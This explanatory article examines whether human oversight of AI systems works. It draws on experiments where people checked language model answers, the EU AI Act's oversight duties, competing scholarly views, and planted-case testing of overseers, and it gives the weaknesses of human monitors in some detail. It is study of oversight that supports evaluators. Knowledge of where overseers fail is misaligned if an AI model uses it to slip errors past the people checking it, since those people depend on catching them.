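In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. It had correctly answered three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

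Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. In the other 576 cases, where the model was right, they ended without the right answer about 103 times (18%). Although the second rate is lower, the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so participants lost more right answers than they gained. Errors made up a quarter of the model's answers in this experiment. If they made up 2% and participants' rates stayed the same, the net loss would be much larger.

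Not all of the 72 successes came from good oversight. In 20 of them, the model's replies included arguments for the correct answer. The researchers credit 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, to participants who drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests an easy way to help overseers, which is to have them ask for the best case against the model's answer before deciding.

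In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%.

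After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants took support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. An overseer could make the same mistake with the knee model by confirming that the highlighted bones matter in arthritis and overlooking the highlighted tag.

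These results make two rows of the first table less certain. People with ample time and a reward for accuracy did not outperform the model, so an overseer with more time or more at stake will not necessarily catch more errors. But the participants were judging single answers and knew little about the subjects, whereas a radiologist can draw on knowledge that the model lacks.

Participants' own knowledge may explain an earlier, more encouraging result. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and copying the model's answers to the rest, which would not work with a model that knows everything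 they do.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and education. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, gives the wording as of July 2026. The companies that supply these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

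| An overseer must be able to | What the tests have found | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Blinded participants did not reliably reject flawed models | How trained staff do after months with one system |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Clinicians followed wrong estimates | Whether awareness changes what they do |
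| Interpret the output correctly | Some heat maps taught people a simple rule but did not help with harder ones | How well staff read the displays they have at work |
| Disregard or override the output | Clinicians did worse with a flawed model than with no model, even with heat maps | How they decide when a real patient is affected |
| Stop the system | Very little, since participants mostly judged finished outputs | Whether people notice a problem in time |

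The first duty most resembles a test with a planted flaw, but reliance on a spurious feature may not produce any anomaly. As long as the hospital's tag correlates with arthritis, the knee model's answers look normal. They look strange only after something changes, for example if X-rays arrive from a clinic that uses a different tag. An overseer who watches for unusual outputs could do her job properly for years without finding the flaw.

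The second duty concerns awareness of automation bias. Awareness is hard to verify and may not be enough, since a doctor can know about the bias and still move her diagnosis towards a high score. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how difficult this duty is to enforce. It also criticises the law for concentrating on providers, because the bias depends partly on the setting in which people use a system.

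For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only 9%. But two people who look at the same misleading display will often make the same mistake, so the real figure could be much closer to 30%.

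These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the law lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety rules, which usually include diagnostic software. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

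The law requires providers to enable oversight but doesn't set a minimum hit rate for overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the knee model comes with heat maps and a warning about automation bias, but finding out whether the engineer would notice the tag requires an experiment.

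### The case that required oversight gives false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that people mostly can't.

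Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often overrode risk scores, but usually to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green also sees a structural problem: agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

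If people can't do this job, requiring them to do it may be worse than requiring nothing, because it makes a bad algorithm seem safe to use. In the example with 20 flawed models in 1,000, suppose a hospital has an automated check that would catch 16 of the flawed models, but drops it because an engineer now reviews every model. If she catches 14, the number of flawed models in use rises from four to six.

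Requiring human oversight can also shift the blame for a system's errors onto the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators. The same chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green points out that the investigators had not chosen to use it.

Green would require agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm, and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works. Without that evidence, an agency should not use the algorithm. The public would also have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could use it.

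This argument is strongest for people who judge one prediction after another, which is how Green defines human oversight. An engineer who decides once whether a hospital should use a model is closer to the institutional check that Green recommends. Green also cites a counterexample in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The article leaves open how far better design could improve oversight.

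### The case that oversight can work

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which she may not be able to do if she is exhausted.
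- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

On this view, an employer could remove the causes of many failures in tests. The knee engineer lacks epistemic access because nobody has told her about the tag or given her a way to test for it. If her bonus depends on launching the model on time, her intentions may not fit the role either. Her failure under those conditions would be weak evidence of how an engineer with better tools and no such bonus would do.

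Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers train on examples of the system's errors and form their own judgement before they see its output. They also suggest that employers separate oversight from duties that conflict with it. A recruiter who must find the best candidates, for example, may be a poor choice to check whether the ranking is fair. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the outcome. A role with no real power may therefore weaken the other conditions too.

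The argument's weakness is that its four conditions come close to describing success. Someone who knows about a risk, knows how to prevent it, and is able and willing to do so will usually prevent it. Giving her that knowledge is the difficult part, and a test with a planted flaw measures whether a particular display and briefing provide it.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed what people do when their new role is unclear. In four workshops, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew the task was oversight but went back to old grading habits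 because of how the answers were laid out. Another in the same group found it hard to focus on oversight with so little information about the AI.

On reflection, the participants preferred to check a selection of answers, such as those with no points or full points, or those that decided whether a student passed. The improved interfaces they designed on paper let overseers sort and group the answers, and two groups of participants left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer. Some participants wanted to start with the answers about which the AI was least confident. That could work for ordinary mistakes but would be a bad way to find spurious features, because a model that relies on a tag may be most confident when the tag is present.

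The workshops produced design ideas but did not measure whether those ideas help people catch errors. Faas and colleagues therefore support the claim that roles and tools affect how people approach oversight, but the claim that better roles and tools make oversight effective still needs to be tested. Both sides could accept an experiment in which overseers with a well-designed role, tools and training look for planted flaws that occur at a realistic rate. The two positions differ most on what to do until someone runs it. Green's is the safer rule for high-stakes uses, because a hospital that wrongly assumes its oversight works may drop other checks.

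### Planted cases as a continuing check

A single experiment can't show whether overseers stay alert for years. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictional threats into the X-ray images of real luggage, a method called threat image projection:

1. Software takes an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb from a library and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag.
2. The screener, who doesn't know which bags contain a fictional threat, clears the bag or marks it as suspicious.
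3. A message reveals the fictional threat and tells the screener whether they caught it.
4. The software records the result.

This gives the airport a hit rate for each screener under working conditions. It also makes threats less rare and gives immediate feedback, which may keep screeners from raising their thresholds. Wolfe's team found support for this in the laboratory, where short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep a better threshold when targets became rare again.

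A hospital could do the same with archived X-rays whose correct diagnosis it knows. It would occasionally show a doctor one of these with a wrong estimate from a flawed model, record her answer, and then tell her the case was planted. No patient would be waiting for the result. The hospital would also need to plant cases with correct estimates to measure false alarms.

Measuring one person's hit rate takes a long time. If the true rate is about 70%, the hospital needs roughly 80 planted errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. If a doctor sees 50 cases a day and one in 100 is a planted error, the doctor would take 160 working days to see 80 of them. An engineer who approves a few models a year would see too few, so the hospital would have to combine results from many engineers.

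Planted cases also test only whether overseers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If the library is small, overseers may start to recognise the images or learn to spot traces of the editing. They would then score well by relying on these spurious cues.

### Questions to ask about a claim of human oversight

1. Does the person judge single outputs, the whole model, or both?
2. What can she do if she objects, and how often has anyone in her position done it?
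3. Has anyone tested her, or people like her, with flaws that the testers knew about? What were the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and how many judgements were they based on?
4. How common and how visible were those flaws, compared with the ones likely at work?
5. Did the participants know what to look for, and does she?
6. How much time does she have for each case?
7. Can she test a suspicion, for example by removing a feature and running the model again?
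8. Who checks her objections, and what share of them prove correct?
9. Are decisions better with her and the model together than with either alone?
10. Which other checks has the organisation dropped because she is there?
11. Who is responsible if she misses a flaw that she had no realistic chance of finding?
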